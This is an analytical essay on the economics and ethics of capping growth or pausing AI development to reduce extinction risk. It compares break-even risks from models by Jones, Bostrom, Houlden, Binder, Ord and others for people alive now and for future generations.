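A permanent ceiling must remove a one-time extinction risk of at least 7.7 percent to make up for the loss of ordinary growth. That threshold rises to 12.2 percent if the world would otherwise have had 10 percent growth, and to 34.5 percent if that growth would also have halved mortality.

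These figures depend on γ, as Jones's do. With logarithmic utility, the three break-even risks for a permanent ceiling are 14, 45 and 64 percent. When γ is 3, they are 5, 7 and 30 percent.

For comparison, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. If they are right and γ is 2, a ten-year delay that halved the risk would be worth the lost wealth. A permanent ceiling that did the same could be worth the loss of ordinary growth, but not the loss of an AI boom. If the boom would have doubled lifespans, the loss would far outweigh the reduction in risk.

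The table assumes that the cap removes all the danger. If the cap left a 5 percent risk of extinction, the risk without it would have to be 16.6 percent, rather than 12.2 percent, to justify giving up 10 percent growth. The calculation also assumes that stagnation is itself safe, which *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) disputes.

### Who should accept more risk

People with different incomes should make this choice differently, because v rises with consumption. A year of life is worth fewer years of consumption to a poor person, who also gains more from growth. "Getting an extra thousand dollars is really valuable when you’re poor," Jones says in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from SIEPR, his institute at Stanford.

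If γ is 2, a year of life for someone who consumes half as much as the average American is worth 2.5 years of her consumption. In the first model, she should accept 10 percent growth at a yearly extinction risk of up to 4 percent, while the average American should refuse it if the risk is above 1.7 percent. A permanent ceiling would have to remove an extinction risk of 16.7 percent to compensate the poorer person for losing 2 percent growth, more than twice the risk it would have to remove for the average American.

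Rich and poor people share the same extinction risk, so no cap can suit both. If rich countries design the guardian around their own preferences, poorer people will get more protection than they would choose and less growth. Jones also sees the opposite danger, since the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

The formula stops making sense for the very poor. When γ is 2, v turns negative below a seventh of American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, which would absurdly mean that billions of people have lives not worth living. Jones fitted the curve to Americans, and it isn't reliable at such low consumption. Logarithmic utility gives a more plausible result. Someone with a fiftieth of American consumption values a year of life at about two years of consumption and should accept a yearly risk of up to 4.8 percent. Jones is probably right that poorer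 people should accept more risk, but we can't tell from his models how much more.

### Pausing to make AI safer

Jones's first model leaves out the growth that would happen without AI, and both of his models hold the danger fixed. Tom Houlden's 2024 post for effective altruists, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, relaxes both assumptions.

He first lets the economy grow at 2 percent a year whenever the AI is off. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10 percent growth under AI and a 1 percent yearly risk, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. In another of his cases, switching the AI on is no longer worthwhile. The change matters less if AI brings much faster growth, because another 2 percent a year adds little for people who are already extremely rich.

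Houlden then considers a six-month pause before people deploy an AI that brings 30 percent growth. Safety research during the pause cuts the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In the most favourable case, the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27 percent. It helps only if utility is not very curved and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9 percent. Otherwise the pause lowers the value of the future by around 0.4 percent.

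In his last exercise, he calculates the best length for a pause if each year of waiting cuts the danger by 10 or 20 percent. In the original results, the best pause in some cases was five or thirteen years, which would cut a yearly risk of 1 percent to 0.6 or 0.27 percent. When utility was more sharply curved, the best choice was not to pause at all.

That last result was wrong. In August 2025, Houlden reported that his code had picked the best option among nearby ones instead of the best overall. With the corrected code, some pause is worthwhile in cases where the original table had none, apparently those in which γ is 2 or 3. He left the old table in the post, so readers who skip the note at the top will see a case against pausing that he has withdrawn.

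The correction makes a temporary cap look better, at least if people use it to make AI safer. How much a pause improves safety depends on how productive the safety research is, and Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured this.

### Paying for safety instead

Governments could also let growth continue and spend some of the proceeds on making AI safer. Jones's 2025 paper estimates how much would be worth spending. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the roughly $85,000 the average American produces in a year. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent.

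In Jones's main case, a 1 percent extinction risk arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one full year's output would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for a decade. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with other values for the danger, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best share averaged 8.1 percent and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. All of these figures exclude future generations.

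Gilson (2026), in an article on the paper, puts one percent of American output at more than $310 billion a year. Jones told him the right amount to spend is far more than anyone spends now.

In a third of the simulations, the best amount to spend was zero, either because the risk was tiny or because spending did little to reduce it. In the main case, for example, no spending would be worthwhile if the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent.

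A ten-year freeze on 2 percent growth would cost an average of about 9 percent of income during the decade, close to Jones's average for safety spending. But people get their full income back if the spending stops after ten years, whereas the freeze leaves them 18 percent poorer at every later date than they would have been. The freeze would therefore be the better choice only if it reduced the danger considerably more than the spending did. It might do so if safety research turns out to be ineffective, because enforcing a freeze does not require solving the technical problem of making AI safe.

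### What is a year of life worth?

Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach much more cautious conclusions with a similar model in *The Economics of p(doom)*. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity.) In one of their examples, AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent and the discount rate is 3 percent. The acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 45 percent when γ is 1, but it falls to 0.28 percent when γ is 1.5 and to about 0.001 percent when γ is 2.

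Curvature explains only part of that drop. Their tables imply that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption when γ is 1.5, and about 47,000 when γ is 2. For an American, the second figure would value a year of life at nearly $2 billion, and no one behaves as if life were worth that much. If we instead value a year of life at six years of consumption, as Jones does, and keep their other settings, the acceptable risk at a γ of 1.5 rises from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent.

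Jones's value is more believable because it comes from choices people make in practice, such as accepting dangerous jobs for higher pay, but it is still uncertain. For a permanent ceiling that forgoes 10 percent growth, doubling the value to 12 would lower the break-even risk from 12.2 to 6.5 percent.

### Is there a limit to what wealth can buy?

Growiec and Prettner prefer a γ above 1 because most estimates of individual risk aversion are above 1. Those estimates come from people choosing among existing goods, but growth also brings new goods.

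In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell imagines a society whose only consumer good is the horse. Its economists would find that well-being levels off as people acquire more horses, and might conclude that further growth would add little to it. They would be wrong, because they could not foresee the other goods people would later invent. Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023) quotes Trammell's complaint that standard models "arbitrarily understate the welfare benefits of growth".

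Jones is working on the objection himself. In preliminary slides, Trammell and Jones (2026) suggest that well-being from a fixed set of goods may have an upper limit, and that new and better goods are central to raising it.

This could greatly change the break-even risks. Suppose an AI boom brought new goods that immediately raised the highest possible well-being from 7 to 8 units. To break even, a permanent ceiling would then have to remove an extinction risk of 23.4 percent instead of 12.2 percent. The objection is strongest against a freeze on technology, which would keep new goods from appearing. A ceiling on income might still let people swap old products for better ones.

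### Longer lives or more people?

In Jones's formula, longer life raises well-being only by lowering r, which is the ordinary discount rate minus the birth rate plus the death rate. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. The resulting rise in acceptable extinction risk, from 4.9 to 29 percent, comes entirely from having more people alive. If the birth rate fell by as much as the death rate, r would stay at 2 percent and the acceptable risk would stay at 4.9 percent.

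Jones anticipates this worry and offers a second example, in which the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live. Someone who wants to maximize total well-being, without discounting the future, should accept an extinction risk of up to 50 percent in exchange. But the population doubles in this example too. If births halved as lifespans doubled, total well-being would not change, and there would be no reason to accept any risk.

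The assumption that mortality halves matters even more at low discount rates. When Jones lowers the discount rate net of births from 1 percent to −0.45 percent, the acceptable extinction risk for infinite consumption and halved mortality rises to 91 percent at a γ of 2. Without the fall in mortality, it is only 3.1 percent. The 91 percent figure reflects the well-being of ever larger populations in the distant future, which might never exist if people who expected to live for 200 years had fewer children.

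The formula also describes one living person who discounts her own future at 1 percent a year and has a 1 percent yearly chance of dying. On this simpler reading, births don't matter, because a longer life is a gain to her however many children other people have. The 29 percent figure is more convincing as a measure of what she should accept for herself than of what is best for humanity.

### Extinction and ordinary death

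Jones's models treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of people. Each person faces the same risk of dying in both cases, but the two are very different for humanity because the survivors of a disaster that kills one person in ten can rebuild and raise children. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, and that this could justify lower cutoffs.

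Growiec and Prettner add an argument from evolution. A family line can survive the death of some members if others reproduce, but this doesn't protect it against a danger that strikes everyone at once. Natural selection should therefore have favoured more caution about shared risks than about individual ones. This might explain the instinct, but it doesn't show that the instinct is correct.

They suggest that extra aversion to extinction would act like a higher discount rate, but that seems a poor way to represent it. In their results for 30 percent growth and a γ of 1.5, the acceptable risk stays at 0.28 percent when the discount rate rises from 3 to 5 percent, whereas someone with a special dread of extinction should accept much less. It would be more direct to count extinction as worse than the loss of everyone's well-being. If it is twice as bad, every break-even risk halves, and a permanent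 ceiling that forgoes 10 percent growth would need to remove a risk of only 6.1 percent to break even.

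## How does the answer differ for people alive now and for future generations?

Many people alive now would die before a long growth cap ended, but most of the people it might save from extinction have not been born. Whether the cap is justified depends on whose interests count. On the person-affecting view, only people who already exist count, while the impersonal view also includes everyone who might live in the future, a potentially far larger group.

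Bostrom has argued from both views and reached very different conclusions about delay. His 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence considers only existing people, while his 2003 and 2013 papers take the impersonal view, which also counts future generations.

### A chance to live for 1,400 years

Without superintelligence, people alive now will live about 40 more years on average. With the medicine that Bostrom expects from superintelligence, everyone's yearly risk of death would stay at 0.07 percent, that of a healthy 20-year-old, and people would live another 1,400 years on average (roughly 1/0.0007). If launching the superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, the average person can expect 1,400 × (1 − x) more years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 97 percent.

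The limit depends on how much longer people would live. Bostrom gives the figures for 60 and 1,400 years, and the same formula gives the other two.

| Average years left after a successful launch | Highest risk at which launching raises expected lifespan |
|---|---|
| 48 | 17% |
| 60 | 33% |
| 80 | 50% |
| 1,400 | 97% |

Halving the risk of death at every age would add about eight years of life, as in the first row. Curing many diseases without slowing ageing would therefore justify a much smaller gamble than Bostrom's headline figure.

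These limits are also break-even risks for a cap that blocks superintelligence forever. If superintelligence would let people live for 1,400 years, such a cap would lengthen the expected lives of people now alive only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 97 percent. Under Jones's formula, the break-even risk was 34.5 percent for a permanent cap that forgoes 10 percent growth and doubled lifespans. His figure is lower because he assumed a much smaller gain in lifespan and discounted later years.

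Bostrom assumes everybody gets the new medicine. If only one person in ten got it, the limit for the average person would fall to 77 percent. Someone who knew she would never get it would have no reason to risk her life for it.

### How long to wait for a safer launch

People could also wait until superintelligence is safer. In Bostrom's model, people die at a constant rate m₀ of 1/40 a year before the launch and m₁ of 1/1,400 afterwards, while safety research shrinks the remaining risk at a rate r. Expected lifespan is greatest if the launch takes place once the risk has fallen to

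**p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)**

If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, r is 0.105 and p is 19 percent. To see why p is about that high, suppose the risk is 20 percent. Another year of research would lower it by two percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting would cause about as many deaths as it prevented. At lower risks, it would cause more deaths than it prevented.

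The best delays in this model are:

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk of 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Long delays are best only if the starting risk is high and research is slow but still useful. Fast research soon makes the launch safe enough, and very slow research is usually not worth waiting for.

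Bostrom then discounts later years at 3 percent, assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, and treats each extra year as worth less to people who already expect many. The next table adds these refinements one at a time. The delays are Bostrom's, for the case where research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year. The break-even risks are new calculations from his values, for a permanent ban with no safety progress.

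| Assumptions | Break-even risk for a permanent ban | Best delay at 20% risk | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer life only | 97% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| Discounting at 3% | 44% | 2.6 years | 11 years | 16 years |
| Life also twice as good | 72% | None | 7 years | 11 years |
| Extra years also matter less | 61% | 1.1 years | 8 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting has the largest effect on the case for a permanent ban, because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future. It usually favours waiting, but it can favour an earlier launch if life afterwards would be much better, because an impatient person wants that improvement sooner.

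For the last row, Bostrom uses a curvature of 0.26, which he takes from studies of how people value longer life. This curvature applies to years of life and is separate from γ, which applies to consumption. At 0.26, doubling someone's remaining life makes it worth 1.67 times as much to her. She would refuse a coin toss between doubling her remaining life and dying immediately, but would accept if the chance of death were below 40 percent. Few people would take that much risk, so even the most cautious row probably understates how long people would want to wait.

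The best time to pause may be late in development. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the actual system instead of its weaker predecessors. In one illustrative scenario, a system capable of a full launch already exists, and research lowers the risk at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the following five years and 2 percent after that. The best pause then lasts 3.6 months if the starting risk is 5 percent, 1.3 years if it is 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 percent.

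Bostrom's slogan for this policy is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A compute cap like the one in MIRI's draft treaty would instead stop development before researchers have the system they most need to study.

### What a cap would cost people alive now

The next table applies Bostrom's yearly death rate of 1/40 to growth caps. Bostrom does not do this himself, so the figures are new calculations. At that rate, a fraction e^(−t/40) of the people now alive are still living after t years. The break-even risks assume that the cap delays superintelligence for as long as it lasts, that it removes all the danger, and that later years count as much as earlier ones.

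| Length of cap | People now alive who die before it ends | Break-even risk for people now alive |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 22% | 21% |
| 20 years | 39% | 38% |
| 50 years | 71% | 69% |
| 100 years | 92% | 89% |
| 200 years | 99% | 96% |
| Permanent | 100% | 97% |

For people alive now, a two-century cap is nearly the same as a permanent one. Goertzel's AI Nanny must hand over control within 200 years, but it could meet that deadline after almost everyone who had agreed to it had died. Even with the eighty years of delay that Yudkowsky and Soares mention, 86 percent of people would die before it ended.

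Assuming a constant death rate makes short caps look worse than they would be. Only about 0.75 percent of the world's people die each year, because so many are young. About 8 percent of people now alive would die during a ten-year cap, rather than 22 percent, and the cap's break-even risk would be about 7 percent. Long caps would be slightly worse than in the table, since hardly anyone alive now will still be alive in a century.

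This also changes Bostrom's advice about timing. With real death rates, and research that removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to about 7 percent, instead of 19 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best delay is roughly ten years rather than eight months. So even someone who cares only about living people could support a cap of about a decade, if researchers use the time well.

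### Priority to the worse off

An average hides how much the acceptable launch risk varies with age. Someone in her late eighties faces a yearly risk of death of about 10 percent. If research removes 10 percent of the remaining AI risk each year, the model's formula implies that she should want to launch at any risk below 48 percent. A healthy 20-year-old loses almost nothing by waiting another year and should hold out for a much safer launch.

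Bostrom considers the implications of prioritarianism, the view that benefits to the worse off count for more. Old, sick and poor people tend to have less to lose and more to gain from superintelligence, and many of them cannot wait for better odds. Giving their interests extra weight therefore favours an earlier launch. Bostrom thinks that poor people have fewer years left on average, even though their countries' populations are younger, because life expectancy there is so much lower.

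A different view of old age would favour waiting. Perhaps dying before 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond it adds little. Old people would then have little at stake, and children would have the most to lose from a failed launch. Bostrom replies that old age seems unappealing mainly because it brings illness, loneliness and dependence, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

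He is probably right that more healthy years would still be worth having at 90. His assumption that the worst-off people would share in the benefits is weaker. If treatments for ageing spread as unevenly as Covid-19 vaccines did, the poorest people would bear the full risk of extinction and might die before the treatments reached them. Giving priority to the worse off would then be a reason for caution, or at least for deciding who gets the treatments before anyone launches.

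### Would people accept these odds?

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom reduces people's interests to the length and quality of their own lives, when most people also want humanity to continue. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom does consider concern for relatives, but he leaves out anyone not yet born. He reckons that this concern roughly cancels out, since old people worry about their grandchildren and young people worry about their parents.

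How much people care about the distant future is uncertain. In a 2019 study by the psychologist Stefan Schubert and colleagues, most people did not consider human extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone, but most did when told that survival would lead to a very good future. Bostrom, replying to critics online, points out that governments spend far more on current citizens than on preventing climate change or managing nuclear waste. But someone can care more about her own children than about distant descendants and still be horrified at the thought that those descendants will never exist.

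Häggström also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. That is reasonable, but a growth cap should have to meet the same demand, because people who die waiting for a cure the cap has blocked may not have agreed to wait.

Another critic points out that Bostrom's simplest model, like Jones's, treats a chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of the same share of people. If a launch killed 97 people in every 100 and gave the other three 1,400 years each, people would get 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 they have now. Hardly anyone would consider that acceptable. Yet anyone who cares about the future at all should prefer it to Bostrom's gamble, because some people would certainly survive.

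Bostrom answers that the 97 percent limit is only the risk below which a launch raises life expectancy, and that calling such a risk acceptable would be highly misleading. His later models add other considerations. He also distinguishes deliberately killing people chosen by lottery from allowing technological progress to continue, and notes that the lottery would leave some people with far longer lives than others. The distinction may explain why the lottery seems more monstrous, but it does not make a high risk of extinction any more attractive.

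Bostrom's broader defence is that he never set out to say what humanity should do. He claims only that the person-affecting view may be part of a more plausible and complex view, not that it is correct. He leaves the impersonal analysis for future work and disclaims support for "any particular policy prescriptions". Häggström calls this a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which Bostrom can make a bold case for speed and retreat to a modest claim when somebody objects. The criticism is partly justified, because Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence in his conclusions without adding that this holds only for existing people.

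In the model, a little concern for future generations justifies a considerably longer delay. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year. With Bostrom's death rate of 1/40, the best delay for existing people is eight months, after which the risk is 19 percent. If they would give up a tenth of their expected lifespan to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait almost 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6 percent.

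### When humanity is the patient

Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, asks when humanity as a whole should launch a superintelligence that could protect it from other existential threats. The risk of waiting is then that one of those threats ends humanity first. Ordinary deaths no longer determine the timing, because other people are born and humanity continues.

That chance is much smaller than an individual's risk of dying. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, used an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year. If superintelligence would remove that risk, and research removes 10 percent of the remaining AI risk each year, it is best to launch when the AI risk is just under 1 percent. An AI risk that starts at 20 percent takes about 29 years to fall that far. Under the same conditions, Bostrom's model for existing people gives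 a delay of eight months, or roughly ten years with real death rates.

Binder was nevertheless surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. It would be rational if other dangers were greater than the Stern Review assumed, or if research made AI safer more slowly. Binder also worries that selfish developers who value their own survival would have reason to take larger gambles than humanity should. Sharing safety techniques with them might not help, since they might respond by launching sooner.

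### Astronomical waste

On the impersonal view, delay at first seems disastrous. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom calculated how many lives humanity forgoes while it puts off settling space. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once, and humanity would forgo about 10¹⁴ lives for every second of delay. If future people were minds running on computers, the figure would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

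Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, though one might think humanity should hurry. His reasoning can be reconstructed in four steps.

1. Suppose that a settled future would last T years and that every year would be equally valuable.
2. A delay of d years loses a share d/T of that value.
3. An existential catastrophe loses all of it, so lowering the probability of catastrophe by Δp saves a share Δp.
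4. A delay is therefore worthwhile whenever Δp is greater than d/T.

If the future lasts one billion years, lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom put the figure at over 10 million, because galaxies last for billions of years. The number of lives lost per second of delay doesn't affect the result, because a more populous future increases the losses from catastrophe and from delay in the same proportion.

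Delay also leaves fewer galaxies for future generations, because the expansion of the universe is moving distant ones permanently out of reach. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that each year of delay loses roughly one part in five billion of what humanity could reach. At that rate, a delay of about 50 million years would lose as much as one additional percentage point of existential risk.

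The next table compares the two views for a cap that delays the whole future and removes all the danger. The middle column uses Bostrom's model of existing people, and the last column assumes the future would otherwise last a billion years.

| Length of cap | Break-even risk for people now alive | Break-even risk for everyone who might live |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 21% | 0.000001% |
| 200 years | 96% | 0.00002% |
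| 10 million years | 97% | 1% |
| Permanent | 97% | Close to 100% |

A 200-year cap would be terrible for people alive now but would matter very little over humanity's whole future. Short caps that greatly reduce the danger do well on both views, so anyone who gives weight to both should look for those.

The last column depends on not discounting future well-being. At a discount rate of only 1 percent, a ten-year delay would reduce the present value of the future by almost 10 percent, and what happens in a million years would count for practically nothing. Many philosophers think it wrong to care less about people merely because they live later. But without discounting, the calculation treats ten years of lost cures as almost no loss to humanity, so we should be cautious about relying on it alone.

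### Why an endless cap is different

A permanent cap never lets humanity reach the future that makes a delay worth its cost. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), sorts existential catastrophes into four kinds:

- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity, meaning productivity and control over nature close to the highest that are feasible.
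- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity.
- **Flawed realisation:** humanity reaches maturity but permanently fails to make good use of it.
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then loses them for good.

One form of permanent stagnation is "plateauing", in which progress levels off somewhat above today's level but far below technological maturity. Bostrom's example is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change, perhaps using universal surveillance and drugs that alter people's minds to stay in power. A guardian that capped technology forever would produce the same stagnation, even if it left people alone in every other way.

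Bostrom considers the loss comparable to extinction. A mature civilisation could settle other star systems, use energy and matter far more efficiently, and give people much longer and better lives. By his estimate, a billion people living on Earth for another billion years would add up to 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. The reachable universe could support at least 10³⁴ years of human life, or about 10³² such lives. A civilisation confined to Earth would achieve only one part in 10¹⁶ of what was possible. If the value of lives simply adds up, a permanent cap is justified only if extinction is otherwise almost certain.

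By contrast, Bostrom describes a delay of several million years as "brief". On his view, the exact length of a temporary cap is therefore almost irrelevant, while the chance that the cap never ends is extremely important. For example, suppose a cap lowers the risk of extinction from 10 to 5 percent but has a 6 percent chance of becoming permanent. Humanity's chance of reaching its potential then falls from 90 percent to slightly over 89 percent (0.95 × 0.94), so the cap does more harm than good. On the impersonal view, whether a cap is worthwhile could depend entirely on whether a monopoly would lift it.

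The difference between a ceiling on the economy's size and a limit on its growth rate matters most for future generations. At 2 percent growth, the economy becomes a million times larger in about 700 years. At 1 percent, it takes about 1,400. No one alive now would see either date. But over a billion years, a limit that cut growth from 2 to 1 percent would amount to a delay of about 700 years, while a ceiling would stop growth permanently.

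Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. If it burns just enough fuel to hover, it seems stable for a while but crashes when the fuel runs out. To reach safety, it must keep rising, which uses more fuel in the short run. The comparison is a useful argument against a cap with no plan for what comes next. But it assumes that hovering cannot last, which is much less obvious for a civilisation than for a rocket.

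### Does faster progress bring the end closer?

"Astronomical Waste" treats delay as a loss, although a small one. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord shows that whether delay is a loss at all depends on how humanity's history ends. He pictures history as a curve showing how valuable each year is, with the area under the curve as history's total value. Advancing progress by a year moves the rest of the curve one year earlier. Whether that helps depends on whether humanity also ends a year earlier.

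The same reasoning applies in reverse to a growth cap. Suppose a year at today's level is worth 1 unit and a year at the height of a future civilisation is worth 1,000. A ten-year cap adds ten years at today's level before progress resumes.

If humanity ends on a fixed date for reasons unrelated to progress, such as a natural disaster that no technology could prevent, the cap adds ten years worth 1 unit each and removes ten years worth 1,000 units each, for a net loss of 9,990 units. But if humanity ends because it reaches a certain technology, the cap also delays the end by ten years, so later generations lose nothing and the total rises by 10 units.

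Ord thinks we know too little about what will end humanity to say which case applies, so he considers the usual argument for faster progress unproven. The uncertainty undermines the argument for slowing progress in general just as much, because postponing a catastrophe gains only a few more years like the present. Ord thinks it may be better to advance some kinds of progress relative to others, which can change where humanity ends up as well as when it gets there.

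This favours a selective cap over a broad one. A guardian that holds back dangerous AI while safety research continues might permanently lower the chance of catastrophe. A cap on all income and technology would slow safety research as well as dangerous AI development, and could leave humanity facing the same danger a few decades later.

### Would a modest civilisation be a catastrophe?

Many people would find it absurd to put a peaceful, comfortable society in the same category as extinction. If a permanent cap left everyone with today's American standard of living, people could still raise children, make friends, write novels and improve their governments for hundreds of millions of years. Most of them might never think about the galaxies they were not settling.

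Bostrom's conclusion relies on three explicit assumptions: that people's lives usually have positive value, that the value of separate lives adds up, and that a life counts equally whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. Someone who cares about how well people live, and not about how many there are, has much less reason to regret leaving galaxies unsettled. If the cap changed neither the number of people nor the length of their lives, then on Jones's figures, with γ at 2, a permanent ceiling at today's American level would lose only a seventh of humanity's potential. The break-even risk would be 14 percent instead of nearly 100.

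Bostrom accepts that an existential catastrophe is not bad by definition, and that one kind could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one. A permanent cap that saved humanity from certain extinction would be an example. He also mentions the philosopher James Lenman, who argued that it hardly matters when humanity dies out, as long as it is not too soon. Lenman would presumably not object to a civilisation that stayed modest until it died out.

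Another philosopher, Robert Adams, values humanity's future as a set of shared projects passed from one generation to the next. A capped civilisation could continue many of them, such as pursuing justice and peace and developing artistic traditions. But Adams also includes the potentially endless search for scientific knowledge, which a cap on technology would eventually stop. On his view, permanent stagnation would be a serious loss, but far less bad than extinction.

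The best argument against a permanent cap holds even if we are uncertain about population ethics. Bostrom points out that we may be badly wrong about what is valuable, so it makes sense to keep humanity's options open until people understand the question better. A civilisation that chose to limit its growth could reverse that choice after a thousand years, but if a guardian made the choice permanent, later generations could not correct it even if they discovered it was a mistake.

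## Would capping growth make a catastrophe less likely?

A guardian could stop engineered plagues, invasions and rival superintelligences without limiting anyone's income. The safety benefit of a growth cap is therefore only the risk it removes beyond what the same guardian would remove without it. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is 0.5 percent with no guardian, 0.1 percent with a guardian that doesn't cap growth and 0.05 percent with one that does. The guardian alone would remove 0.4 percentage points of risk, and the cap would remove only another 0.05.

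The cap is worthwhile if the risk it removes, multiplied by the value of the future at stake, exceeds the welfare that people forgo.

### How much yearly risk a cap must remove

The earlier break-even risks were for a danger that strikes once, such as the launch of a superintelligence. Other dangers, such as nuclear war, recur every year. The figures below are new calculations for those dangers, using Jones's values with γ at 2. Well-being is 6 units a year today and can never exceed 7, and the effective discount rate, r, is 2 percent. A constant yearly hazard of extinction, h, acts like extra discounting, because it makes every later year less likely to happen. A permanent ceiling that removes the whole hazard breaks even when

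**6/r = 7/(r + h) − 1/(r + h + g)**

The left side is the value of a safe future without growth, and the right side is the value of a dangerous future with growth at rate g.

| What the ceiling forgoes | Yearly hazard it must remove | Chance of extinction in a century at that hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 2% growth | 0.16 points | 15% |
| 10% growth | 0.27 points | 24% |
| 10% growth and halved mortality | 0.77 points | 54% |

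In the last row, r on the right side is 1.5 percent because people live longer if growth continues. The thresholds hardly change if a little risk remains under the ceiling.

The Stern Review assumes an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, which is too low to justify a permanent ceiling on growth, even if the ceiling eliminated that risk entirely. But a ceiling is easier to justify for people who care more about the distant future. If the effective discount rate is 0.1 percent instead of 2 percent, a ceiling that forgoes 2 percent growth has to reduce the annual risk by only 0.016 percentage points to be worthwhile.

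### When the monopoly would otherwise end

A guardian needs a cap only if some rival would eventually catch up without one and end its protection. Until then, the guardian protects people equally well with or without the cap. So the cap holds back growth from the first day but removes no risk until the rival would have caught up.

The guardian's monopoly could last a very long time without a ceiling. If the guardian stands still with a thousandfold lead and its rivals grow by 2 percent a year, they need almost 350 years to catch up. With Jones's values, a ceiling imposed today would not be worthwhile in that case, even if everyone were certain to die on the day the monopoly ended. That day would have to be less than about 130 years away. If rivals grow by 10 percent a year, they catch up in about 70 years, and a ceiling today is worthwhile if the hazard after that would be at least 1.9 percent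 a year.

A guardian with a long lead should therefore wait to impose a cap. Waiting loses no protection, even for people who don't discount the future, as long as the cap begins before a rival gets dangerously close. The guardian would need a safety margin, since rivals may hide their strength and a cap is harder to impose on people who have already grown strong.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom made the best-known case for restraint in a 2019 paper, "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with household materials, for example, cities would probably not survive for long.

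The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups of their own citizens from using a destructive technology, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and at least some people would use such a technology if they had it. Devastation means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, or a loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

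A growth cap would slow the invention of new technologies, and a permanent ceiling on technology would end it. But the remedies Bostrom examines most closely are intensive policing and effective global governance. He thinks a general halt to technology would be very hard to achieve, and so harmful that it might itself be an existential catastrophe. His argument therefore supports having a guardian much more than having a cap, since a guardian already provides the policing and governance.

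A cap helps most with inventions that cause disaster before anyone can respond. Before the first nuclear test, physicists had to work out whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they correctly concluded that it would not. In 1954, though, an American hydrogen bomb turned out about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted. If the physicists had made an error of that size about the atmosphere, no police force could have undone the damage.

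Critics reply that inventions also change how dangerous other inventions are, as when a vaccine protects people from an engineered virus. Suppose an urn holds two balls, one a dangerous invention and the other its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the dangerous one comes out first half the time, but if they draw both together, it never appears alone. On this view, broad and rapid progress is safer than slow progress because antidotes arrive sooner. A regulator who cannot tell dangerous inventions from antidotes would hold back both. Bans may also restrain the wrong people. Companies that make reactor fuel would obey a ban on enriching uranium with lasers, but a state that wants a bomb might ignore it.

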